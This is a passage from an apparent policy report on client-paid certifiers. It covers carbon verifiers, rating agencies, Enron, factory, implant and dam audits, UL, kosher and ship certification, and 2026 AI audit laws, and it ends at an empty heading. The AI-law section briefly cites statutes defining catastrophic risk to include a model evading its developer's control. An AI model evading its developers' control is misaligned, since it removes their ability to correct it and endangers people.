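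Verra argues that a verifier's job is to check whether a project followed the rules, not to invent better ones. The International Association of Validation and Verification Bodies, which represents verifiers, likewise said that the programme operator is responsible for issuing credits. This is a fair defence of a verifier that correctly applied a bad rule. But it weakens the claim that verification makes a credit trustworthy, which is why buyers are told to value verification. Giles and Coglianese make this point in their reply, noting that the industry has called verifiers the backbone of credit integrity.

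### Would a different payment system help?

Verra defends the payment system by pointing out that the party seeking certification usually pays in other industries too, and asks who else would pay. A central fund paid for the audits in Gujarat. Verra also says prices must be negotiated because projects differ so much. That is a good argument against charging one flat fee for every audit, but a central body could negotiate a separate fee for each one.

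The industry has considered having registries hire the verifiers. The *Continuous Improvement Work Program report* (2026) from the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM) collects the views of registries, verifiers, developers and other experts. They thought either the registry or the developer could pay if the system had strong safeguards, and they did not formally recommend changing who pays. A registry that earns more when it issues more credits would also have a conflict of interest when choosing a verifier.

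The participants did recommend other changes. Verifiers would receive much of their fee before reaching a conclusion and declare that no payment depended on a favourable result. Verification firms and individual auditors would both rotate. Developers could not change verifiers while serious questions remained open, and a shared database would record rejected and cancelled projects. The last two proposals directly address shopping for a lenient verifier. Paying early reduces the immediate reward for leniency, but verifiers might still be lenient in the hope of repeat business.

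Rotation may be hard to arrange because suitable verifiers are scarce. In 2025 ICVCM counted about 80 verifiers across 14 crediting programmes, and only 11 of them could work in five or more. Under the United Nations' older offset programme, ten firms did about 99 per cent of verifications in the latest reporting period. Participants warned that fixed fees would underfund complex audits, and suggested guidance on how many days an auditor should spend on each kind of project. Such guidance could expose implausibly cheap audits, like those in Gujarat, before anyone relied on them.

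### The EU's rules on sustainability labels

Since 27 September 2026, sustainability labels that businesses show to consumers in the European Union have had to come from a public authority or be based on a certification scheme with independent checks. Under this rule, set by Directive (EU) 2024/825, a company can no longer invent a green label and award it to its own products.

The scheme must publish its requirements and admit every business that is willing and able to meet them, on fair terms. The scheme's owner must consult experts and other interested parties when writing the standard. The scheme must also have procedures for dealing with violations, including suspending or withdrawing the label.

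A third party must monitor compliance through an objective procedure. That party's competence and its independence from both the scheme's owner and the business must be based on international, EU or national standards. Separating the standard-setter from the certifier would prevent an industry body from both writing a label's rules and judging whether its own members meet them.

The directive allows a business to choose and pay its own certifier and does not require back-checks. A scheme can therefore comply even if its auditors compete for work from the businesses they judge. Public requirements make it easier to compare standards, as campaigners did with forest labels, but they are less useful for checking whether auditors enforce those standards.

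The directive also bars businesses from using carbon offsets to claim that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive effect on greenhouse gas emissions, even if a verifier has approved the credits. Businesses may still advertise their support for climate projects, as long as they do not present it as reducing the product's own impact.

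## Case reports of failures after certification

After a disaster, investigators can seize a certifier's e-mails and question its staff. The five cases here come from finance, clothing, medicine and mining.

### Mortgage ratings

The banks that arranged mortgage securities chose and paid the rating agencies. By some accounts the three main agencies issued 98 per cent of all ratings, so each knew which rivals a disappointed bank would turn to. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, blames the inaccurate ratings on the agencies' drive for market share, pressure from banks, poor models and too few staff. The Center for Public Integrity reports that internal documents described the raters as "beholden" to the banks. Managers threatened to fire analysts who lost business, according to Truthout's *Big Profits Drove Faulty Ratings at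 Moody's, S&P*.

An agency could lose a deal it was willing to rate if its terms were stricter than a competitor's. In May 2004, an S&P employee reported losing a large mortgage deal to Moody's because S&P had asked for at least 10 per cent more protection against losses. The employee wanted colleagues to address the difference before the next deals came in.

The agencies knew in 2006 that mortgage defaults were rising but kept issuing investment-grade ratings, according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis*. In July 2007 they began downgrading securities by the hundred. The subcommittee's staff thought these downgrades, perhaps more than any other event, set off the crisis. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up, concluded in 2011 that the crisis could not have happened without the agencies.

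Moody's said in its defence that it had believed its ratings. *Testimony of Nicolas Weill* (2010), given to the commission, states that in early 2007 Moody's thought the securities had sufficient protection. The subcommittee's criticism of the models partly supports this defence. The subcommittee also partly blamed rules that favoured highly rated assets. Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, put the SEC's lack of oversight first among the causes in *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010). The settlements of 2015 and 2017 ended the US government's main cases, so no trial decided how much of the failure was deliberate.

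### Enron and Arthur Andersen

The energy company Enron chose Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest audit firms, and kept it for 16 years. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron was using partnerships, some of them run by its own finance chief, to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Andersen had earned $5.7 million for advice on these arrangements.

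In February 2001, senior Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They talked about its aggressive accounting and about fees that could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Carl Bass, a reviewer inside Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's accounting, and Andersen took him off Enron's work in March 2001 after Enron complained. A client can thus get a strict reviewer removed without changing audit firms.

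That November, Enron cut its reported profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million, and in December it went bankrupt. Andersen's chief executive told Congress that Enron had hidden a side agreement that would have changed the accounting for the most important partnership, but he admitted that Andersen had misjudged the accounting for another. An investigation for Enron's board concluded in 2002 that Andersen had not met its professional responsibilities.

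The criminal case against Andersen concerned its destruction of Enron documents, not the quality of its audits. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies that August. In 2005, when almost nothing was left of the firm, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge's instructions had let the jury convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong.

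Andersen's collapse is often cited as proof that a certifier's reputation is valuable. It does show how much a certifier can lose, but also that the prospect of such a loss may not be enough to prevent a bad audit. Andersen's worldwide revenue was over $9 billion a year, so even a 1 per cent chance of losing it all outweighed everything Enron paid. But the partner in charge of the Enron audit had built a career on that one client, while the whole firm would bear the losses from a scandal. Reynolds and Francis found that audit offices were usually stricter with their largest clients, so Enron may have been an exception.

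Andersen's collapse is also weaker evidence that the market punishes bad audits than it looks. In June 2001 the firm paid the SEC a $7 million penalty over its audits of Waste Management, and it remained one of the largest audit firms. Many clients left in early 2002, before the verdict, but prosecutors indicted the firm that March, and a conviction would threaten its right to audit listed companies. Even a client that still trusted Andersen would have had good reason to leave.

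### The Ali Enterprises factory

Ali Enterprises made clothes in Karachi, mainly for the German retailer KiK. It was certified under SA8000, Social Accountability International's standard for working conditions. Factories normally choose and pay their SA8000 certifier. The Italian firm RINA issued the certificate on 20 August 2012 without ever visiting the factory, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case*. RINA had subcontracted the audits to RI&CA, which lacked accreditation under the standard and, the campaign says, had an unusually high approval rate in Pakistan.

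The campaigners do not mention any other certifier that had refused the factory, and they do not establish that RINA knew it was dangerous. One employee who had worked there for five years told the Clean Clothes Campaign that fire extinguishers were put up only on days when auditors came.

A fire broke out on 11 September, three weeks after certification, and killed more than 250 people. RINA then suspended its SA8000 work in Pakistan. Just Style's *Auditing firm RINA defends actions over fatal Ali Enterprises fire* (2018) reports that the company has defended its actions. In 2020 a Pakistani court found that the fire was arson, part of an extortion attempt, and sentenced two men to death. A fire-safety check is supposed to ensure that people can get out however a fire starts, but the factory's exits were locked.

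Survivors' groups and their European allies took RINA to Italy's OECD contact point, an office that mediates complaints about multinational companies but cannot order them to pay. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* reports that after months of mediation, RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have paid the families and required it to improve its audits. *Pakistan*, an article carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, argues that the certificate did harm because it left neither the owners nor KiK with a reason to make the factory safer.

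### PIP breast implants

European law let makers of medical devices choose and pay the private body that certified their products. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) used TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. From 2001 to 2010, PIP filled implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for human use. Up to 400,000 women in as many as 65 countries received them, according to Crown Office Chambers' *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling*.

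PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted that the company had hidden the silicone from TÜV Rheinland's inspectors, who announced their visits in advance. A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013. The closest thing to an earlier refusal was a warning letter about PIP's manufacturing, which the US Food and Drug Administration sent after inspecting its plant in 2000. The letter concerned saline implants, so it did not reveal the silicone fraud.

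TÜV Rheinland has maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves. Courts have disagreed about whether this defence is enough. A French court held the firm liable in 2013, but an appeal court cleared it two years later, which meant that hundreds of women might have to repay their damages (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015). In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that such certifiers have no general duty to test products or make surprise visits, but must act if they have evidence that a product may break the rules.

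In February 2021 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence held that TÜV Rheinland should have noticed that PIP had bought far too little gel from its only authorised supplier for the number of implants it made. The court ordered €3,000 for each of more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). A Paris court also found TÜV Rheinland negligent that May, though the company's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) notes that the court dismissed many of the claims. In 2023 the Aix court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

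German courts rejected claims against the certifier over the same fraud and the same inspections for which it was held liable elsewhere. The last German claim failed in 2023, after more than 240 decisions in the firm's favour, according to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023).

### The Brumadinho dam

The Brazilian mining company Vale chose and paid the engineers who certified that its dams were stable. Prosecutors say that the engineering firm Tractebel declined to certify a dam near the town of Brumadinho, which held tailings, the waste from processing iron ore. They say Vale then stopped using Tractebel for regular inspections of the dam, citing differences over how to assess safety. Engineering News' *Vale fired inspection firm that failed to certify dam* also reports the prosecutors' allegation that Vale had replaced reluctant auditors more than once. BBC's *Brazil dam* reports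 that two firms refused to certify and lost the work.

Vale turned to the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certifier separate from TÜV Rheinland. The subsidiary had €4 million of contracts with Vale at and around the site. One was for advice on liquefaction, in which solid waste suddenly flows like a liquid, so the firm was judging a danger it was also being paid to fix.

TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated a safety factor of 1.09, meaning the dam was only 9 per cent stronger than the forces acting on it. Even that figure relied on untrustworthy water-pressure readings, according to World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019). In May 2018 an employee wrote that everything suggested the dam would not pass. TÜV SÜD certified it in June and again in September. Internal e-mails suggest that staff feared losing Vale's business, and criminal investigators found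 that the firm had lowered its standard to reach the required result, according to *Dammbruch von Brumadinho* (2026) by ECCHR, a human rights organisation that helped bring a criminal complaint in Germany. Prosecutors also allege that Vale executives told a TÜV SÜD engineer to sign or risk losing the contract, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil prosecutor arrests employees of Vale, German auditing firm*.

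On 25 January 2019 the dam collapsed onto the mine's offices and canteen, killing 270 people. The families count 272 dead, including the unborn children of two women who were killed.

TÜV SÜD says that its declaration described the dam's condition at the time, and that the accompanying report told Vale to avoid drilling, heavy machinery and explosions. The company also notes that witnesses told a Senate inquiry in Brazil of explosions nearby on the day of the collapse. A panel appointed by Vale's lawyers found no record of explosions that day, according to Claims Journal (2019). But engineers at the Polytechnic University of Catalonia, working for Brazilian prosecutors, later identified drilling on the dam as a possible trigger. If they are right, Vale ignored the report's warning against drilling. That would not fully excuse the certifier, because a dam that can collapse from drilling has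 a very small safety margin.

The SEC (2022) accused Vale of manipulating safety audits to obtain fraudulent certificates, and the company settled for $55.9 million in 2023. Criminal hearings in Brazil against employees of Vale and TÜV SÜD began in February 2026 and are scheduled to run until May 2027. In June 2026 Brazil's Superior Court of Justice refused engineers' requests to end the case, according to Correio da Manhã (2026).

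In Munich, more than 1,500 claimants are seeking about €600 million from TÜV SÜD. Their lawyers, Pogust Goodhead, report in *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026) that after three days of hearings in May 2026, the court said it would call technical experts and witnesses, including TÜV SÜD employees. Nascimento (2026) reported in *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos* that the engineers who had certified the dam were due to testify there by December. Munich prosecutors expected to finish a separate criminal investigation by early 2027. No court has yet ruled on whether TÜV SÜD is liable.

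### Shopping, catering and narrow checks

| Case | Signs of shopping | Signs of catering | What might have exposed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage ratings | Banks could take deals to the easier agency | Pressure on analysts who lost business | Testing ratings against the rising defaults of 2006 |
| Enron | None between audit firms | Andersen removed a reviewer after Enron complained | A reviewer the client could not remove |
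| Ali Enterprises | None reported | None proved | A surprise visit |
| PIP | None reported | None proved | Comparing gel bought with implants made |
| Brumadinho | Vale allegedly replaced firms that refused | E-mails about losing business, and an alleged threat | Outside review of the engineers' own figures |

Brumadinho shows most clearly how clients' shopping for a certifier can lead the certifier to cater to them. TÜV SÜD's engineers knew they could lose the work if they refused to certify the dam, because other firms already had. A public record of refusals, similar to the announcement listed US companies must make when they change auditors, would have helped here, but not in the PIP case, where the certifier apparently never found the fault.

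In Karachi and at PIP, the client prepared for the inspector's visit, so an auditor chosen and paid by somebody else could have seen the same extinguishers on the wall and the same approved gel in the store. Removing the conflict of interest might have made the auditor more suspicious, but unannounced back-checks like those in Gujarat would have addressed the deception directly. RI&CA's reported approval rate could reflect catering to clients, or just quick and careless audits.

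### What failures cannot show

All five clients chose and paid their certifier, but this does not show that the arrangement raises the risk of failure. If 95 per cent of all certificates came from certifiers hired this way, and who pays made no difference to the risk, five failures picked at random would all involve such certifiers 77 per cent of the time. To learn whether the arrangement raises the risk, we would also need to know how many certificates did not fail under each system.

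Damning e-mails present a similar problem. Engineers and analysts often express doubts before approving something, and investigators read those messages only when the approval proves wrong. A fair test would compare the Brumadinho e-mails with e-mails about dams that did not fail.

The only evidence about TÜV SÜD's other certificates is a March 2019 letter in which it told Vale that it could not confirm the stability of any of nine listed dams, because its calculations had used optimistic assumptions. This suggests that it had been lenient in more than one decision. But the firm wrote the letter less than seven weeks after the collapse, when another wrong approval could have ruined it and an unnecessary warning would have done it little harm, so it may have become too cautious by then.

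## Paid certifiers that kept their standards

A toaster maker pays a laboratory to test its product for fire risk, a biscuit company pays an agency of rabbis to certify its recipe as kosher, and a shipowner pays for the survey a tanker needs to stay in service. All three can choose their certifier and move to a rival, as Vale did at Brumadinho. Yet much of the certification in these trades has stayed fairly strict for decades. This historical comparison uses three cases picked because they went well and has no control group, so it can suggest but not prove what protects a certifier's standards.

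### Underwriters Laboratories

Fires repeatedly devastated American cities in the late nineteenth century, and electric wiring added a new danger. The engineer William Henry Merrill ran his first safety test on 24 March 1894 with two employees, $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional fire insurers' organisations, according to *Our History* by Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Insurers wanted honest tests because they paid when buildings burned. Merrill's operation became UL in 1901.

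From 1916, UL's income came entirely from fees paid by the manufacturers whose products it tested. Lytton (2014), in *Competitive Third-Party Regulation*, describes UL's safeguards. UL charged the same fee whether a product passed or failed. Its test results needed approval from councils whose members had no commercial interest in the product, including insurers' representatives and government engineers. It rotated factory inspectors between routes in larger regions and barred all staff from accepting gifts.

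The insurers had stopped paying for the tests but still relied on them. They required UL-approved building materials as a condition of cover, and they investigated fires for signs that UL had passed a bad product or set too low a standard. A manufacturer that used a lenient laboratory therefore risked having insurers reject its certificate.

The evidence that UL stayed rigorous consists mainly of scholars' overall judgements, not back-checks. Lytton cites Ross Cheit, who studied private safety standards of the 1970s and 1980s and found most of them reasonable and the rest more often too strict than too lax. Cheit also thought that testing laboratories went to great lengths to ensure labelled products met the standards, partly because they feared lawsuits. However, at least one critic has argued that UL set some standards too low because it spent too little on research, and manufacturers have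 accused it of setting others too high to favour their competitors.

UL's early record provides little evidence of how competition affects a certifier's standards, because UL dominated the market. In 1922 its own magazine published an article defending a monopoly as long as no rival was equally competent and sincere. The US workplace safety regulator now recognises several competing laboratories, and rivals have reduced UL's share of the market. In 2012 UL moved its testing and certification into for-profit businesses under a non-profit parent. Cheit's research predates that change, so the best evidence of UL's rigour comes from a time when its clients had fewer alternatives.

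### Kosher food

Kosher certification started badly. According to The Jerusalem Post, thirteen poultry distributors paid for the 1914 murder of Bernard Baff, a New York chicken retailer who had testified against them in a price-fixing case. In 1925 the city's Department of Markets estimated that 40 per cent of the meat sold as kosher was not. Kosher meat needs a specially trained slaughterer and constant supervision, but it looks like any other meat, so butchers could make money by selling cheaper non-kosher meat at the kosher price. By the late 1930s, the city and state together had 16 inspectors for 18,000 kosher food businesses.

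Packaged food made cheating less profitable because a factory needs only periodic inspections and can spread their cost over thousands of packets. Food companies had been paying local rabbis directly. Alexander Rosenberg, who took over the certification service of the Orthodox Union (OU) in 1950, had the companies pay the OU's central office instead, which gave its rabbis a fixed salary whether or not a product passed.

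Lytton (2013), in *Kosher*, counts more than 300 private certifiers, though the five largest have over 80 per cent of the US market. They compete for food companies but also depend on one another's work. An agency that certifies ice cream, for example, relies on whichever agency certified the vanilla extract. If the ice cream has 20 ingredients certified by other agencies, and each certificate has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the ice cream has an 18 per cent chance of containing something that is not kosher. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance is 2 per cent. Agencies therefore inspect each other's methods and refuse ingredients from certifiers they do not trust, so those certifiers' clients lose sales.

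Shoppers also monitor kosher certifiers. About 12 million Americans buy food because it is kosher, and 8 per cent of them, or roughly a million people, are religious Jews. Many in this group read ingredient lists closely, report suspicious labels to the agencies and warn each other about unreliable certifiers. A food company that wants to sell to them needs a certificate they will accept, as in Lerner and Tirole's model, where sellers must satisfy wary buyers.

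The OU certifies half a million products a year, investigates about 500 doubtful uses of its symbol and takes action over about 50. Those figures include only problems that somebody noticed. New York State's inspections are closer to an independent check. Between 2005 and 2010, state inspectors made more than 3,700 visits to nearly 900 food factories and recorded four violations and sixteen warnings. In 2011 the state dismissed ten of its eleven kosher inspectors to save money. The inspection results suggest far less fraud than the 1925 estimate, but that estimate concerned meat, and factories had less to gain from fraud, so certifiers can take credit for only part of the improvement.

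Mistakes still occur, and each of the big agencies publishes several warnings a month about products it has certified. Critics accuse the OU of cutting corners and of demanding unnecessary certification to collect more fees. Rabbis disagree about some of the rules, so there is no neutral standard for judging these complaints.

Private food-safety audits, another kind of certification in the same industry, failed badly. One auditor rated the Peanut Corporation of America "superior" shortly before its products caused a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people. Federal inspectors then found dead rodents and holes in the roof. Food companies often pay for these audits too, but shoppers do not see the results on the package.

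### Ships that change certifier

A classification society surveys a ship's hull and machinery against its own rules. Many countries that register ships also let these societies issue official safety certificates on their behalf. The shipowner chooses and pays the society, and may be tempted to transfer to a more lenient one when facing an expensive repair. Societies compete for transfers. The American Bureau of Shipping, in its *Transfer of Class FAQs*, promises owners "the most cost-effective and responsive service possible".

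The leading societies, which belong to the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), have agreed on rules to stop owners from escaping repairs this way. IACS's *Procedure for Transfer of Class* (2021) sets out the steps:

1. The owner asks the new society to take the ship and authorises it to obtain the ship's record from the old society.
2. Within two working days of the request, the old society lists all overdue surveys and all "conditions of class", which are repairs or checks that it has ordered by a certain date.
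3. The new society cannot issue even an interim certificate until someone has dealt with everything overdue. If the ship is at least 15 years old, the old society has to complete these surveys and conditions itself.
4. The new society carries out its own survey, and the old one makes its detailed survey records available within a month.

When a ship changes classification society, orders that are not yet due move with it and keep their deadlines. Passenger ships sometimes changed society without essential safety plans, which worried the European Commission. Since January 2026, owners of passenger ships have had to give the new society fire-control and ventilation drawings, according to IACS's *Technical Background (TB) documents for PRs issued after 1 July 2009* (2025). The rules bind only societies subject to IACS's quality checks, so an owner can still apply to a society outside the scheme.

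### The Erika

An earlier version of the transfer agreement was in force when the tanker Erika moved to RINA, the Italian firm that later certified the Ali Enterprises factory. Three other IACS members had already classed the ship, which was built in 1975. *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika*, by the French commission on accidents at sea (CPEM), describes what each inspection found.

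In February 1998, RINA's surveyor found holes in the deck and places where the plating had lost up to 68 per cent of its thickness. RINA judged the ship unacceptable without major repairs, so the owner had not simply switched to a society that would overlook its condition. After repairs that summer, RINA gave the ship its highest class. RINA's survey included about 7,000 thickness measurements, which the commission thought too few for a ship of that size. Some of the structure in one pair of ballast tanks was still about a quarter thinner than it should have been.

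In November 1999 a RINA surveyor found more thinning in the same tanks. RINA ordered new measurements by January and let the ship sail. On 12 December the Erika broke in two off Brittany with about 31,000 tonnes of heavy oil on board, and the spill fouled hundreds of kilometres of coast.

Port officials also examined the ship at least once a year and detained it twice, and oil companies inspected it seven times in its last year. None of them examined the structure inside the tanks, usually because the ship was loading or unloading. Since all these inspections left out the same part of the ship, the later ones added little protection.

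RINA said it had acted correctly and had no information about structural problems on the Erika's sister ships, according to MarineLink's *RINA Says Hull Crack Caused Erika's Doom*. In August 1999, RINA had recommended that Malta, where the Erika was registered, suspend the safety certificate of the company managing the ship, but Malta did not. French courts nevertheless found RINA liable for negligent certification. RINA paid €35.8 million towards damages of roughly €500 million, according to ITIC's *ERIKA* (2024).

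MarineLink's *RINA Strikes 22 Ships From Register* (2000) reports that RINA withdrew its certification from 22 ships in the first three months of 2000 after internal checks. RINA may have been too lenient with those ships before, or it may have raised its standards after the disaster. ABS's *Annual Review 1999* says that RINA had been under direct government control until a few months earlier. ABS is a rival with an interest in keeping governments out of the business, but the example still counts against the idea that public control alone makes a certifier strict.

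### Publishing detention rates

Port officials can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it. The Paris MoU, an agreement among mostly European maritime authorities, publishes how often its inspectors detain ships for faults they blame on the certifier. The table is based on Paris MoU's *Recognized Organization Performance Table 2023-2025* (2026):

| Certifier | Inspections | Detentions blamed on the certifier | Rate |
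|---|---|---|---|
| American Bureau of Shipping | 6,270 | 5 | 0.08% |
| DNV | 18,350 | 26 | 0.14% |
| RINA | 6,878 | 25 | 0.36% |
| Hellas Naval Bureau | 106 | 6 | 5.7% |
| The eight certifiers with over 1,000 inspections each | 67,989 | 161 | 0.24% |
| All other certifiers | 6,195 | 141 | 2.3% |

A classification society's ranking helps determine which ships inspectors target. An owner who picks a society with a poor record can therefore expect more inspections and delays, which makes a lenient certificate less attractive. Societies also use good rankings to attract clients. The Polish Register of Shipping's *PRS in the Elite “High Performance” Group of Paris MoU* advertises "tangible benefits for shipowners".

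The eight largest certifiers account for 92 per cent of the inspections in the table, so most owners have not moved to the certifiers with the worst records. But those certifiers survive, and their rate is almost ten times as high. They may be more lenient, or they may attract older and worse-kept ships, which would also happen if owners were shopping for leniency. The figures do not show how much publication has changed certifiers' behaviour, and port inspectors can still miss corrosion inside a tank, as they did on the Erika.

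Inspectors currently decide whether the certifier was responsible for each serious fault. From July 2027, the Paris MoU will instead link each fault in its rankings to whichever certifier issued or endorsed the relevant certificate, according to its *Information on new RO performance calculation*. This leaves less to the inspector's judgement, but certifiers may be blamed for damage that occurred after their last survey.

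### Why these certifiers stayed strict

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that UL's system works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it would injure. That probably helps, but it is not enough. Investors in mortgage securities bore their own losses and women with PIP implants were themselves harmed, yet certification protected neither group. It may not be necessary either. An oil spill mostly harms people who never hired the ship, but port authorities act for them, and ships certified by the largest classification societies are still rarely detained.

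Kosher agencies have become reliable even though their errors are hard to see. A non-kosher additive makes nobody ill and may not change the taste, but shoppers and rival agencies look for such errors and find them. Quick, visible failures, such as a house fire that an insurer can investigate, may help keep some certifiers strict, but they don't explain the kosher agencies' reliability.

Liability explains the pattern less well. Fear of lawsuits may have kept UL careful, and RINA paid for its part in the Erika disaster. But in 1995 Britain's House of Lords ruled that a classification society owed no duty of care to the owners of cargo lost on a ship it had certified. Kosher agencies mainly fear for their reputation, although fraud laws support them.

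Mutual checking works only if a certifier is harmed by a rival's leniency. A kosher agency that accepts a rival's certificate for a non-kosher ingredient puts its own symbol on non-kosher food. S&P and Moody's also knew something about each other's standards, but each could win business by matching the other's leniency.

Lytton gives two further reasons. The first is that a few large certifiers can agree on common standards more easily than many small ones. But three agencies issued nearly all credit ratings before 2008, so concentration is not enough on its own. The second is a sense of mission. Early UL engineers worked for less than they could have earned elsewhere, and many religious Jews consider it a grave sin to cause another Jew to eat non-kosher food. A sense of mission may matter a great deal, but it is hard to measure or to create by law.

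RINA's record suggests that outside checking matters more than a firm's character. The ships it certifies now have a low detention rate in ports that inspect them and publish the results. In Karachi, where no comparable system existed, RINA certified a clothing factory it had never visited. This is only weak evidence, because certifying ships differs from certifying factories in many other ways, but it is similar to the Gujarat finding that the same audit firms reported more honestly under the new system.

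The three histories point to six conditions that may protect a certifier's standards when clients pay:

| Condition | UL | Kosher food | Ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone harmed by leniency can reject the certificate | Fire insurers | Observant shoppers and other agencies | Port authorities |
| They can discover errors | Fire investigations | Labels and ingredient checks | Port inspections, but rarely inside tanks |
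| A lenient certificate costs the client money | Trouble getting insurance | Lost sales | More inspections and delays |
| A pass earns the certifier no more than a failure | Same fee for both | Fixed salaries at the OU | Weak, since only a ship that stays in class brings future fees |
| Changing certifier does not erase bad findings | No specific rule reported | Agencies share warnings about unreliable certifiers | Transfer rules among the main societies |
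| No single client matters much | About 69,000 manufacturers | More than 10,000 US producers | Many owners, some with large fleets |

The top three conditions seem most important because they give the client a reason to want a strict certifier. Each was missing or weak in the failures. People who breathe exhaust fumes cannot reject a garage's certificate, PIP's patients could not discover what was in their implants, and a generous rating on a mortgage security saved money for the issuing bank and often for the insurer that bought it.

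## What AI audit laws and bills say about choosing and paying the auditor

In 2026 Illinois and California enacted laws on outside audits of AI systems and their developers, and members of Congress introduced a bill, the FRONTIER Act. Under all three, the developer may pay the auditor, and no public body assigns one. They differ on whether an audit is required, whether the auditor needs a licence, and who sees the report.

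The Illinois law and the federal bill concern catastrophic risk. Both define it as a foreseeable risk that an AI model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A model might do this by helping someone make a biological weapon or by evading its developer's control. Both texts apply to frontier developers, which are companies that train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Larger frontier developers must publish a "frontier AI framework", their own plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks.

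### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 19 May, had replaced the bill's whole text. Under that version, frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must hire a third-party auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, which include publishing a framework and following it.

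The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. Neither party may have a "financial interest" in the other, a term the amendment does not define. It presumably covers owning shares, and it cannot cover the audit fee, which the amendment's next sentence allows. It is unclear whether the term covers a consulting contract, which US law often forbids for company auditors.

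An AI auditor in Illinois does not need a licence, so the state has none to withdraw if the auditor does poor work. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the amendment sets no penalty for an auditor that writes a false report.

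The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, though the developer can make it read documents on the premises and forbid it to take notes or copies. Its report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements, assess the developer's internal controls, list the staff who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest.

The report goes first to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Officials can ask to see the report, but the developer may still redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as the developer describes and justifies what it removes.

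The developer also writes much of the standard for its own audit. The law lists ten topics that a framework must cover, such as how the developer decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, but it lets the developer choose what to say about each one. Even an honest auditor could therefore pass a developer whose framework requires very little.

### California: from a liability shield to a voluntary scheme

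An early version of California's SB 813 offered developers a much larger reward for an audit. If a designated private body had certified their AI, they would have had protection from some lawsuits over harm it caused. Legislators later removed that protection. The state Senate approved the final version by 37 votes to none on 30 August 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September, although some commentators had been calling the bill dead in July.

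Under the enacted text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that an auditor performed an audit under a recognised standard is relevant to a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system but does not decide it. The text mentions only that the audit took place. A court could presumably also consider the result, so an audit that found serious faults might hurt the developer that commissioned it.

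SB 813 creates an official status, independent verification organization (IVO), for auditors that want it, but does not require any developer to have an audit. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must set out how an auditor can gain and lose that status. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary and says that the law takes effect on 1 January.

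An IVO may take payment from the party it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but not on terms that depend on the result. It must manage its conflicts of interest and remain free of its client's control. The law prohibits "operational or management dependence" on the client but sets no limit on how much of an IVO's income can come from one developer, so the agency would have to decide whether an IVO with a single large client was independent enough.

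The agency's procedures for suspending or removing an IVO must account for false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. Each IVO must also report to the agency and the legislature each year on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence.

These annual reports do not have to include any audit results. SB 813 also does not require IVOs to send their findings to the state or require developers to publish them, so a developer could commission reports from two IVOs and show people only the better one. A related measure, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors by 2029.

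### The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a yearly audit for large frontier developers and a second check for very large ones. A large frontier developer is one that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. For a very large one, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A start-up that had earned $100 million and spent $2 billion over three years would need the yearly audit but not the second check. Illinois would not require the start-up to be audited, because its revenue is too low.

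The yearly audit closely resembles the one in Illinois, and much of the wording is identical. The developer hires the auditor, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor, who does not need a licence, checks whether the developer has followed its own framework.

The federal version would give the government more influence over the standard and more access to the findings. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. The developer could redact the published report, as in Illinois, but a separate clause would require it to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

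### Licensed verifiers for the largest developers

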